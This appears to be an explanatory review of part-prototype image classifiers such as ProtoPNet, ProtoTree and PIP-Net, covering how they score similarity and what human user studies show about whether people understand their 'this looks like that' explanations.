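# Do people understand part-prototype explanations? Human studies of "this looks like that" image classifiers

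## How a part-prototype model explains a decision

A part-prototype model is an image classifier that decides by measuring how closely parts of an image resemble learned parts of training images. Given a photograph of a woodpecker, it returns the species name and the comparisons that led to it, for example that the bird's head and wing resemble those in training photographs of the same species. Most neural networks that classify images return only the name and a probability. The first part-prototype model was ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced for birds and cars. The paper appeared at a conference in 2019, and much of the literature dates the model to that year.

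Dozens of variants followed. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, surveyed 53 papers on these models from leading venues, including 45 that presented methods. They found that researchers seldom evaluate the explanations with domain experts, people trained in the subject of the images, because doing so costs too much. This gap is awkward because the models are promoted on the claim that a person who sees the comparisons will understand the decision.

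Researchers test most part-prototype models on CUB-200-2011, or CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered the images from the photo site Flickr. The dataset also includes the positions of 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes such as belly colour. Some pairs of species, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert bird watchers. A lay user, meaning someone without training in birds or machine learning, can find the wing in these pictures but can rarely check the species. Caltech also warns that CUB overlaps with ImageNet, the large image collection on which most of the underlying networks were first trained, so accuracy figures on CUB may be somewhat inflated.

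### From photograph to class score

ProtoPNet begins with an ordinary convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to produce a 7 by 7 grid called the feature map. Each of the grid's 49 cells, or patches, holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes one region of the photograph. Training, rather than a person, determines what each number represents.

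A prototype is a vector of the same length, so the model can compute the straight-line distance between it and every patch. The distance is small where the network encodes a region of the photograph much as it encodes the prototype. ProtoPNet converts each distance into a similarity and keeps only the largest. For prototype $p_j$ and patches $z$, the similarity score is

$$s_j = \max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

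where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A distance of zero gives the highest possible score, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and a very large distance gives a score near zero. Because of the maximum, a prototype counts once, wherever in the image its best counterpart lies. The prototype and that best counterpart together make a match. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026), which extends a method of formal explanation to newer designs, still sets out from this formula.

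The model then adds up the evidence for each class $k$:

$$\text{score}_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, s_j$$

The weight $w_{kj}$ links prototype $j$ to class $k$. It starts at 1 if prototype $j$ belongs to class $k$ and at −0.5 otherwise. The model predicts the class with the highest score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model has two classes, woodpecker and sparrow, and three prototypes. The new photograph has only three patches (a head, a wing and a branch), and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001.

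| Prototype | Squared distance to head | Squared distance to wing | Squared distance to branch | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker head | 0.01 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 4.61 |
| Woodpecker wing | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 3.04 |
| Sparrow head | 0.25 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 1.61 |

The top score is log(1.01 / 0.0101) = log 100, or 4.61. With the starting weights, the woodpecker class gets 4.61 + 3.04 − 0.5 × 1.61, about 6.8, and the sparrow class gets 1.61 − 0.5 × (4.61 + 3.04), about −2.2. Softmax converts these totals into a probability above 99.9 percent for the woodpecker. The bird's head counts twice, strongly as a woodpecker head and weakly as a sparrow head, because the design allows one region to serve as evidence for several species.

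In the last stage of training, a penalty usually shrinks the negative weights towards zero. Chen and colleagues added it to discourage reasoning of the form "this is a woodpecker because it is not a sparrow". If those weights reach exactly zero, the tally in the example becomes plain addition, with totals of 7.65 and 1.61. But the penalty does not forbid negative weights, so Elhadri and colleagues simplify the original design when they describe ProtoPNet's weights as constrained to be positive.

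The prototypes begin as free vectors. Training requires only a species label for each photograph, with no labels for parts such as heads or wings. One term in the training objective draws at least one patch of every image towards a prototype of its own class, and another pushes the image's patches away from the prototypes of other classes. In the projection step, the algorithm then replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class. Each prototype is now exactly the encoding of a region in a real photograph, so the user can be shown that region.

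Projection moves the vectors, so it could change the model's decisions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the move is small and the winning class is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per class, their bound requires a lead of roughly 14 to 16 points of class score, more than the woodpecker's lead in the example above.

### What reaches the user

For each prototype, the user sees a row showing the training photograph with a box around the prototype, then the new photograph with a box around the matching region and a heatmap of where the similarity is high. The row also includes the similarity score, the weight and their product. In Chen and colleagues' example of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head match has a similarity score of 6.499 and the wing match 4.392. A newcomer can't tell whether 6.499 is high, because the display doesn't show the maximum possible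 score, which depends on $\varepsilon$ (in the invented case it is 9.21).

ProtoPNet has 10 prototypes per class, or 2,000 on CUB. A complete account of one decision therefore requires 2,000 comparisons, as Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) pointed out in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*. Chen and colleagues' illustration shows only a few rows for the winning class and a few for a rival.

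The boxes can mislead. The software makes the heatmap by stretching only 49 values over some 50,000 pixels, then draws the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5 percent of those pixels. If they are in opposite corners of the image, the box also includes everything between them. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, give an example in which the heatmap falls on irrelevant background but the box also covers part of the subject, which makes the prototype seem more sensible than it is. For their own experiments, they traced the outline of the most active area instead.

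Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, also locate the weak point in the step from vector to picture, which is not guaranteed to be faithful. The tally is faithful by construction because it is both the explanation and the computation.

### Later designs that people have judged

ProtoPNet's successors keep the comparison with training patches but change the rest of the model. ProtoTree, by Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, arranges the prototypes in a decision tree. At each fork, the model compares the image with one prototype and computes their similarity as exp(−distance), a number between 0 and 1 that sets how the weight is split between the "present" and "absent" branches. A pruned tree for CUB holds about 200 prototypes, but a single decision passes through only about eight of them.

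Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, worried that the prototypes of one class could overlap in meaning. Their model, TesNet, pushes a class's prototype vectors towards right angles and separates the classes. It scores a patch by projecting it onto a prototype rather than measuring the distance between them. It too ties each prototype to a real training patch.

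*Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduces ProtoPool, which lets species share prototypes. It uses 202 prototypes for all of CUB and assigns each species at most ten, so two yellow warbler species can use the same yellow-feather prototype. The similarity score is the maximum over the image minus the average, which favours a prototype that responds to one small area over one that responds to the whole background. Rymarczyk and colleagues also objected to ProtoTree's use of absence as evidence, because it may classify a bird as a sparrow for lacking red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, which many species lack.

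*Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) splits each prototype into four or nine pieces that shift position with the pose of the bird. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the prototype and image feature vectors, and an explanation marks several small regions instead of one block.

PIP-Net, from 2023, was designed to fix a different fault. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues argued in *PIP-Net* that earlier models are built on the assumption that images of one class should share prototypes. They imagined a class of clip-art pictures that contain a sun or a dog. Such a model could meet its training objective with a single prototype that stands for both, which no person would guess. PIP-Net is therefore first trained to assign two altered views of the same patch, which people would still consider similar, to one prototype. Each prototype gets a presence score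 between 0 and 1. Class weights cannot be negative, and near-zero scores for every class count as an abstention. One version for CUB has about 495 prototypes, of which about ten are used in a given decision and four contribute to the score of the winning class.

*OPAL* (2026) describes methods that extract prototypes from an already trained classifier without changing its predictions. *DisParQ* (2026) learns part concepts without labels. In a test, 120 online participants rated how consistent its prototypes were and tried to find them in new images.

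### Why the designers expected people to understand

Chen and colleagues reasoned that a network should be as easy to follow as a human expert if it classifies images the way experts explain their own decisions. Radiologists compare a suspected tumour with typical tumour images, and someone naming a sparrow may point to its head and wing bars. Chen and colleagues objected that post-hoc methods, which fit an explanation to a finished network, may misdescribe what it computes, and that attention maps mark the regions that matter but, unlike prototypes, offer no known case to compare them with.

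The PIP-Net paper and the *Co-12 Recipe* both appeal to psychology, citing recognition-by-components, Irving Biederman's 1987 theory that people recognise an object by dividing it into parts. Nauta and colleagues add that natural example images are more informative to people than synthetic ones, which is a reason to show a real patch. ProtoTree's designers modelled it on Guess Who?, a board game in which a player narrows down a set of faces with yes-or-no questions. They noted that a person could print out the whole tree.

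The argument that these models are interpretable rests mostly on an analogy with human reasoning. Elhadri and colleagues summarise the usual case in three claims: the final layer is a simple linear sum, the decision rests only on prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. Anyone can confirm the first two by reading the architecture. The third depends on the viewer, and ProtoPNet's training objective doesn't address it. The objective rewards vectors that separate the species and has no term for whether a person would recognise the part. Chen and colleagues openly chose not to measure the interpretability of individual units and pointed instead to the similarity between the network's reasoning and a human's.

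### What understanding requires

Davoodi and colleagues break interpretability into testable properties. A person should be able to recognise what a prototype refers to, find it similar to the matched region, and make sense of the decision that follows from the tally of matches. Explanations usually serve a purpose, so understanding one also requires using the result well.

It is hard to tell which feature a prototype represents. A box around a woodpecker's head could stand for the red cap, the bill, or the head's outline against the sky. The explanation doesn't include a verbal label or show whether colour, shape or texture produced the score, so two users can infer different rules from the same box.

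A person who accepts the match agrees that the two regions look alike in the relevant respect. A score of 4.61 means only that two vectors are close together, and the model's measure of similarity can differ from a person's judgment.

The tally is easy to add up, but the user can't interpret the woodpecker's 4.61 and 3.04 without knowing that the sparrow had only 1.61, and on CUB the winning species has 199 rivals. Forward simulation directly tests whether people understand an explanation by having them predict the model's output from it. Nauta and Seifert argue that an explanation with understandable prototypes should be enough for the user to arrive at the model's prediction.

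To use the result well, people need appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is more accurate than they are and not following it otherwise. Single ProtoPNets classified between 76 and 80 percent of cropped CUB photographs correctly, so 20 to 24 percent of their answers were wrong. The models give prototypes, boxes and scores for wrong answers too. An explanation that looked equally convincing for right and wrong answers would not help people decide whether to follow the model, however clear it was.

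A user can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Someone who ignores the pictures and looks only at the total score may still rely on the model sensibly, provided that high totals tend to accompany correct answers. Another user may recognise every part, agree with every match and get the sum right, yet still accept a wrong answer because no prototype covers the mark that distinguishes two sparrow species.

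## The tasks and comparisons used to test users

The result of a user study depends heavily on the task participants are given, because a person can follow one part of an explanation and misread another. Researchers have asked people to pick the better of two pictures, guess a model's answer and diagnose patients.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels. In an application-grounded evaluation, domain experts use the explanation in their real work or a shortened version of it, as when doctors diagnose patients with a model's help. As one baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend measuring how much explanations from other people help with the same task.

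A human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay users can do it. This costs less and allows many more participants, and it suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time. Experiments that show CUB photographs to online workers are human-grounded.

A functionally grounded evaluation replaces human judgement with a computed metric, such as the number of prototypes. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate for types of model that human experiments had already validated. But Davoodi and colleagues found that in much of the work on part-prototype models, researchers had assumed the models were interpretable.

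### What each task can show

| Task | What the person does | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between prototypes | Picks the better of two | 50% |
| Accepting or rejecting a prototype | Says whether it is acceptable | None, unless there is a known right answer |
| Rating similarity | Gives a match a number, such as 1 to 4 | None |
| Naming the class | Says which class a set of prototypes belongs to | 1 divided by the number of options |
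| Agreement task | Says whether one explained prediction is right | 50% |
| Distinction task | Picks the correct class from several explained candidates | 25% with four candidates |
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's output | 1 divided by the number of options |
| Reader study | Judges the same cases with and without assistance | Depends on the diagnosis |

In 2023, Davoodi and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, pairs of prototypes from different models and asked which was better. A direct comparison gives people a frame of reference, but the result is only relative, so a model could win most of its pairs because its rivals are terrible. Davoodi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with "Both" and "None" as extra options, so that workers could accept or reject each prototype. A worker who accepts a box around a woodpecker's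 head has still only judged that the head is a sensible place to look, and may not know which feature of the head the model responds to.

Most accept-or-reject tasks collect opinions. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users who found a prototype inconsistent sorted its example patches into two groups, then said whether each of the two resulting prototypes was an improvement. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) used a task with a right answer. The researchers built a ProtoPNet that relied on misleading image regions (confounding patches) and paid online workers to remove the prototypes that clearly focused on them. Success on this task shows that people can find obvious faults when told to look for them, which is easier than noticing a subtle fault unprompted.

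Ratings let participants express degrees of opinion. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 950 online workers on four explanation methods, including ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Participants rated every ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar). Davoodi and colleagues object that such ratings are unreliable because people differ in how they put numbers on a vague concept. Ratings can also be a poor guide to what people can do. Nauta and Seifert cite a study of a prototype model for text and tables in which participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how well they could anticipate the model's output.

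Some researchers therefore add questions that can be scored as right or wrong. *DisParQ* combined a five-point rating of consistency with a test in which participants chose which of four regions in a new image corresponded to the prototype, so random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. Nauta and Seifert recommend intruder detection, in which people look for the one patch that doesn't belong with the others. In an earlier intruder test, which used image segments from a different method, participants found 97 to 99 percent of the intruders. Nauta and Seifert suspect that the task was too easy and suggest using intruders that partly resemble the prototype.

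Asking users to name the class tests whether they see a set of prototypes as belonging together. The task favours designs like ProtoPNet, which assigns each prototype to a single class. The prototypes along one path of a ProtoTree may come from several classes, so a lower score for ProtoTree is unsurprising. The task also doesn't show whether users can follow the model's decision about a new photograph.

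Kim and colleagues used the agreement task to measure confirmation bias, here the tendency to believe a prediction because it comes with an explanation. They showed each participant ten photographs, five of which the model had classified correctly. Participants chose one of four answers, from confident that the prediction was incorrect to confident that it was correct. Someone who believes every prediction scores 100 percent on the correct ones, zero on the incorrect ones and 50 percent overall, so the two groups need separate scores. *EPIC* (2025), which explains already trained classifiers through prototypes, also scored correct and incorrect predictions separately.

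Kim and colleagues made the distinction task their main test because it forces people to compare explanations. The user sees four candidate classes, each with its own prototypes, and picks the correct one. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, ProtoPNet's explanations were so long that each participant saw only four photographs, all of which the model had classified correctly. The score therefore can't separate recognising the species from anticipating the model's answer, and it doesn't show whether people would catch a mistake. For ProtoTree, participants saw the model's path down to the last two forks, then made those two decisions themselves to reach one of four classes.

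In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output, even when that output is wrong. Davoodi and colleagues listed the ten strongest prototypes for a photograph, each with a class number and a confidence level relative to the strongest. Workers then guessed which class the model had chosen. They could often find the answer by comparing the confidence levels and counting the class numbers, without looking at the birds, so the experiment tests the tally much better than it tests the matches. In their distinction task, Kim and colleagues removed the similarity scores and weights and shuffled the prototypes, so participants had to rely on the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues complained that this hides how the model decides. Both designs are defensible, but they test different parts of the explanation.

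*EPIC* used a simpler version with a chance level of 50 percent. Participants saw explanations for the model's top two classes and picked the class it had predicted.

Another weakness of forward simulation is that, with photographs, people may succeed by recognising the object. To avoid this, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used artificial time series, which are plots of a value over time. Participants practised on 20 examples with feedback, then predicted a simulated AI's answers to 20 more without feedback. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Counterfactual simulation is more demanding because the user must work out how changing the input would alter the output. Nauta and Seifert's review includes only one example of this task with a prototype model, and it concerns text and tables.

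A reader study comes closest to real use. It can show whether assistance improves clinicians' decisions, but clinicians may improve by copying the model's diagnosis and ignoring the prototypes. If they always work unaided first, they may also do better with assistance because they have already seen the case.

### Keeping the answer from leaking in

A participant who already knows the species can answer without using the explanation. Kim and colleagues therefore chose bird photographs, which are hard for most people to classify, and hid the names of both the true and the predicted species. Davoodi and colleagues replaced the names with numbers. If the names were shown, a participant who saw a picture of a fox with the predictions "fox" and "wolf" could pick the right one without looking at a prototype. The drawback is that real users do see the names and may know something about the species.

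Online workers are paid by the job and may click at random. Kim and colleagues accepted only workers in the United States who had completed over 1,000 tasks and had at least 98 percent of their work approved. Davoodi and colleagues required a perfect score on a seven-item qualification test. In each batch of ten questions, they also planted two whose answers they had chosen in advance, and they excluded workers who failed these checks. *DisParQ* excluded 4 percent of participants for inconsistent answers and recruited replacements.

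These filters can also bias a study. The researchers choose the right answer to a planted question about which prototype is better, so a strict filter may select people who share their preferences. The absolute percentages could then be higher than they would be among ordinary users.

Some studies also randomize the order of items to avoid giving participants clues. ProtoPNet normally lists the most similar prototype first, which would reveal which match to rate highly. Kim and colleagues shuffled the prototypes, the candidate classes, and the correct and incorrect predictions. In the *DisParQ* study, participants saw prototypes from three methods in random order without knowing which method produced each one.

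### What the score is compared with

The choice of comparison affects how much benefit a study attributes to prototypes. Suppose that doctors diagnose 70 percent of cases correctly on their own, 80 percent when they see a model's diagnosis, and 81 percent when they also see its prototypes. A study with only the first and last conditions would report a gain of 11 points and might attribute it to the prototypes, although 10 of those points came from the diagnosis alone. If the last figure were 78 percent, the same study would still report a gain of 8 points, even though the prototypes had lowered accuracy by 2 points.

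Only comparing decisions made with the prediction and prototypes to decisions made with the prediction alone isolates what the prototypes add. Both conditions must use the same cases and model answers, and researchers should assign participants at random or have each person work under both. Comparing assisted decisions with decisions made without AI measures the value of the whole system, which a hospital may want to know before buying one, but it doesn't show whether the explanation was worth including.

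Kim and colleagues compared their results with chance because they had hidden the class names. Without an explanation, the prediction would have told participants nothing, and they could only have guessed. Beating chance in this setting shows that the pictures in the explanations contain usable information, but not that they would improve the decisions of someone who also sees the species name and knows how often the model is right.

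Comparing two explanations can show which works better without showing whether either one helps. The explanations may also differ in more than their method, since a ProtoPNet explanation includes training photographs and a plain heatmap does not. When Kim and colleagues added three example photographs to each of two heatmap methods, accuracy on the agreement task rose by about 5 points for one and 7 for the other. An advantage for prototypes over plain heatmaps could therefore come partly from seeing more pictures of the bird.

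### How precise the results are

Participants in these studies differ a lot. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, each with 50 participants, the standard deviation of individual scores ran from about 15 to 36 percentage points. The uncertainty of the average depends on this spread, $s$, and on the number of participants, $n$. A 95 percent confidence interval extends on either side of the average by

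$$t \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t$ is a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks. With 50 participants and a standard deviation of 30 points, this gives 2.01 × 30 / √50, or about 8.5 points. With 10 participants it gives 2.26 × 30 / √10, or about 21.5 points.

If the average score is 55 percent, the confidence interval runs from 46.5 to 63.5 percent with 50 participants and from 33.5 to 76.5 percent with 10. In a four-way distinction task, even the smaller study would show that people did better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. In an agreement task, neither study could rule out guessing, because both intervals include 50 percent. Comparing two models takes even more data. With a separate group of 50 people for each model and the same spread of scores, the interval around the difference is about 12 points either way, so a gap of 5 points between two prototype designs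 could easily be noise.

Part of the spread in scores comes from asking too few questions. If everyone had a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 25 percentage points on a test of four questions and 11 on a test of 20. The choice of photographs adds further uncertainty, because a few unusually easy birds would raise everyone's score. Kim and colleagues reduced this risk by preparing ten sets of images for each study and giving each set to five people.

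### How common user studies are

Elhadri and colleagues searched for papers that introduced new part-prototype models and papers that evaluated such models with people. Apart from methods papers, they kept only three analysis papers and five surveys. Some methods papers include their own user studies, so the number of analysis papers is not the number of user studies. They concluded that the field has no consensus on how to evaluate the quality of these explanations.

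Nauta and Seifert's 2023 review describes four user studies of image prototypes, but the studies differ too much for their percentages to be compared. One consists of Kim and colleagues' experiments. In another, 15 people judged how useful prototypes were for identifying a class. In the third, ProtoPool's developers asked participants how certain they were that a patch distinguished the class. In the fourth, participants chose which of six patches best explained an image and its label, and the researchers checked whether their choice matched the model's.

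Newer studies vary just as much. *Tell me why* (2025) took 50 random examples for each of 77 prototypes and measured consistency as the share that fell into the most common category. In *ProDG* (2026), unpaid participants with no time limit rated explanations from 1 to 5 and also chose between an explanation based on the model's strongest classes and one based on random classes. *PiPS* (2026), which applies prototypes to models that label every pixel of an image, collected 26 valid responses through Google Forms after discarding those that gave the same answer to every question. If scores in a group that size had a standard deviation of 30 points, the average would be uncertain by about 12 points in either direction.

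## Whether people can see what a prototype stands for

A model's prototypes can look sensible to people and still not help them name the class or find the same part in another picture.

### Seven methods judged by online workers

In December 2023, Davoodi and colleagues published a comparison of six part-prototype models: ProtoPNet, Deformable ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, TesNet, ProtoPool and SPARROW. SPARROW is a 2021 variant of ProtoPNet with extra training terms meant to keep each prototype narrow in scope and different from the others. As a baseline they added ACE, which cuts photographs into segments and groups the ones that an existing network encodes in similar ways, but doesn't classify images itself.

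The researchers ran each method on CUB, on Stanford Cars (photographs of 196 car models) and on seven ImageNet classes of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. All six classifiers used ResNet-18, a small network by current standards. The researchers trained them to at least 70 percent accuracy on the birds and cars and 90 percent on the ImageNet classes, except for ProtoPool, which reached only 49.53 percent on the cars. The Mechanical Turk workers only had to know what a bird or a car is, not how to tell one sparrow species from another.

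Workers first picked the better of two prototypes. The researchers told them that a good patch contains only parts that identify the subject, and to imagine someone pointing at the region and saying "this is a bird because of this part". Three people judged each set of ten pairs. After 1,104 of these forced choices, the researchers made new pairs, added the options "Both" and "None", and collected judgements on 1,304 more.

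| Method | Chosen when workers had to pick one | Accepted when "Both" and "None" were allowed |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 73.26% | 95.18% |
| ProtoTree | 63.64% | 89.56% |
| ProtoPNet | 51.65% | 65.50% |
| ProtoPool | 47.41% | 61.11% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 38.04% | 60.26% |
| ACE | 37.64% | 53.25% |
| SPARROW | 38.69% | 51.79% |

Each forced choice has one winner and one loser, so the seven percentages in the first column average about 50 however good or bad the prototypes are. When workers could also answer "Both" or "None", the average rose to 68 percent. Deformable ProtoPNet lost 62 percent of its forced choices, but workers accepted 60 percent of its prototypes.

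The top four methods kept their order in the second experiment, while the bottom three changed places. Each method appeared in roughly 370 of the 1,304 pairs, so a score near 60 percent is uncertain by about 5 points either way, and by more if answers from the same worker or about the same prototype tended to agree. SPARROW and ACE are therefore indistinguishable, and so are ProtoPool and Deformable ProtoPNet. The gap between TesNet or ProtoTree and everything else is too large to be due to chance.

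Even with the extra options, the workers' standard wasn't quite absolute. They accepted 37 percent of Deformable ProtoPNet's prototypes when the other picture came from ACE and 75 percent when it came from SPARROW. That difference seems too large to be chance. The other picture may have changed what workers considered acceptable, or the prototypes shown in the two comparisons may have differed in quality.

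### Why acceptance varied so much

Under these instructions, a prototype can fail by lying on the background or by covering too much, so the acceptance rate mostly measures how often a model's prototypes fall neatly on the animal or the car. Davoodi and colleagues say that TesNet and ProtoTree gave consistently good prototypes on all three datasets. This matches the workers' judgments but doesn't explain them, because the study compared finished models and did not add or remove single components to see which one made the difference.

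Neither separating a class's prototypes nor using few of them is enough by itself for a method to do well. TesNet pushes a class's prototypes towards right angles to one another, which may have helped it, but SPARROW also penalises prototypes that point in similar directions, and it came last. Separation could even make things worse if a class runs out of distinctive parts and the spare prototypes match branches and water instead. ProtoTree may have benefited from having few prototypes, but ProtoPool has about as few, and workers rejected nearly four in ten of them.

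SPARROW's score also shows that training a model to be interpretable doesn't guarantee that people can interpret it. SPARROW was designed to make prototypes semantically coherent, but people accepted barely half of them.

### Naming the class

ProtoTree does much worse when people have to use its prototypes. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) adapted the game Guess Who? by showing 15 users the prototypes for one class and asking which of ten classes they came from. They used a 30-class subset of ImageNet showing everyday things, such as airliners and toasters, so that users wouldn't need bird expertise. ProtoPNet, built on VGG19, classified 97.0 percent of test images correctly, and ProtoTree, built on ResNet-50, classified 91.8 percent correctly.

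In a study by Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, users correctly named the class from ProtoPNet's prototypes 98 percent of the time and from ProtoTree's 55 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The researchers also showed users each prototype with its class and asked, yes or no, whether it was useful for identifying that class. Only 27 percent of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20 percent of ProtoTree's counted as "totally useful".

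It seems odd that people could name the class almost every time from prototypes that mostly fell short of full usefulness. But they named the class from a whole set, and a set needs only one good clue. ProtoPNet learned ten prototypes for the snowmobile. Two of them show the entire vehicle, three show skis, and three show background. Anyone who sees the whole vehicle can ignore the rest. Suppose each of ten prototypes had just a 30 percent chance of giving the class away, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would do so is

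$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

Real prototypes repeat one another, so the calculation is generous, but the ten options were also very different from each other. For example, a image patch showing part of a wing against the sky could not be a toaster.

The standard for a single prototype was also strict, because a usefulness of 100 percent on a yes-or-no question means that everyone who judged the prototype said yes. If all 15 users judged it and each had a 90 percent chance of approving, they would all approve only $0.9^{15}$, or 21 percent, of the time. So although only 27 percent of ProtoPNet's prototypes met this standard, people didn't necessarily find the other 73 percent useless. It is more plausible that people found ProtoTree's remaining prototypes useless, since they failed to name the class nearly half the time.

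The two studies rank the models in opposite orders. Davoodi's workers accepted 90 percent of ProtoTree's prototypes and 66 percent of ProtoPNet's, while Sinhamahapatra's users did far better with ProtoPNet. Differences in the networks and pictures may explain some of this, but the studies also asked different questions. A prototype from one of ProtoTree's early forks can show a clear, well-placed part of something other than the final class. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that the path to "snowmobile" looked like a path to "airplane" until the last prototype, which showed snow. A worker asked whether such a region identifies its own subject would say yes, but a user asked to name the final class would be misled. The 55 percent therefore suggests that showing users a list of ProtoTree's prototypes without the tree can mislead them.

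Users also judged whether each prototype was redundant, but the results are hard to interpret. People often marked a meaningless prototype as non-redundant because it didn't repeat anything. On CUB, the researchers inspected the prototypes themselves and found clear repetition. Five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe, a waterbird with a long white neck, show the neck. The neck helps narrow down the 200 species, but the repeats add little. The snowmobile result therefore probably makes ProtoPNet look better than it is.

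### What the display adds or hides

How people judge a prototype depends on how the software draws it. By default, ProtoPNet draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the strongly active cells in a 7 by 7 grid. If only two cells are strongly active, one in row 2, column 2 and the other in row 5, column 5, the rectangle covers 16 cells, 14 of which are not strongly active. Suppose the two active cells contain sky and a twig, and a woodpecker sits between them. A worker shown the rectangle would see the woodpecker and probably accept the prototype, but would probably reject it if the software outlined only the sky and the twig.

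Davoodi and colleagues outlined the area where activation exceeded 70 percent instead of drawing the default box, partly because the usual heatmaps covered much of the photograph. Their acceptance rates are therefore not comparable with results from studies that kept the box, such as that of Kim and colleagues. Davoodi and colleagues didn't show workers the same prototypes with both outlines and boxes, so we don't know how much boxes would have changed the rates. For prototypes that fall on the background, boxes would very likely have raised acceptance.

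In a related study without human participants, *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) scored ProtoPNet on a benchmark for explanations, first with rectangles and then with similarity maps, which show how strongly each area responds. The two versions received different scores. The benchmark had originally used rectangles for ProtoPNet and maps for every other method, so it had not tested ProtoPNet under the same conditions as the others.

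An outline is less misleading than a rectangle, but it still comes from a coarse grid stretched over the photograph, and each cell of the grid draws on a much larger area than it covers. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) therefore traces the similarity score back through the network to the pixels that influenced it and keeps the top 2 percent. The result can contradict ProtoPNet's box. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues applied a similar method to a prototype of the red-breasted merganser, a diving duck, the box showed the back of the head while the traced pixels were on the beak. They judged the traced pictures more precise but not always more convincing. A user would learn a different rule from each picture, even though both describe the same vector.

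Even with better boundaries, users can't tell from a single blue patch whether the prototype stands for the colour or the shape. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by showing several patches for each prototype. In its design, ProtoConcepts, a prototype is a ball in the network's feature space rather than a single point. Every patch inside the ball gets the same similarity score, so any of them can illustrate the prototype equally well. If the patches share a shade of blue and nothing else, the user can infer that the colour matters. ProtoConcepts was about as accurate as the models it modified.

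Elhadri and colleagues suggest adding a sentence written by a vision-language model, such as a description of a bird's head with orange and blue colouring. The sentence would be easier to read than a row of patches, but someone would have to check that it describes what the prototype responds to and not just what the picture shows.

### The newest tests

The most informative recent study appeared in *DisParQ* in October 2026. DisParQ learns part concepts from DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels, and assigns each small area of an image to exactly one concept. It combines the concepts with a small neural network, whereas ProtoPNet, the classic design, adds up scores. The study compared DisParQ with PIP-Net and with CFM, a method that finds concepts in a network trained on images and text and names them in words. In the paper's main comparisons, PIP-Net also runs on a frozen DINOv2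 instead of the networks its designers trained.

The 120 participants, recruited through the job site Clickworker, each answered 42 questions in about nine minutes. In half of the questions, they rated a prototype's consistency. In the other half, they chose which of four regions of a new photograph contained the prototype, or answered "None of the above". The right answer was the region where the model located the prototype. Participants saw all three methods' prototypes in the same way, through the patches that most activated each prototype.

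| Regions found correctly | All images | CUB | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.05% | 65.00% | 72.86% | 69.29% |
| PIP-Net | 60.12% | 63.57% | 63.57% | 53.21% |
| CFM | 51.50% | 50.00% | 56.67% | 48.57% |

PartImageNet is a set of ImageNet photographs with the parts of each object marked. Guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time or less, so people learned something from the prototypes of all three methods. But even with the best method and several example patches in view, they picked the wrong region almost a third of the time. The model may be at fault, since it may have located the prototype somewhere that no person would call similar.

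Participants' consistency ratings did not always match their accuracy in the finding task. On CUB, they rated DisParQ's prototypes as significantly more consistent than PIP-Net's but found the right region about equally often with both. On PartImageNet, they gave all three methods similarly low ratings but were 16 points more accurate with DisParQ than with PIP-Net, so prototypes that look inconsistent can still be recognisable.

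The study also tested few prototypes, although it had 120 participants. Each person rated seven prototypes per method, and there were three versions of the survey, so the consistency ratings cover at most 21 prototypes per method, seven for each set of images. The statistical tests account for differences between people but not for the chance that another seven prototypes would have been easier or harder. The result is good evidence about the prototypes in the survey but weaker evidence about the other thousand or so concepts in DisParQ.

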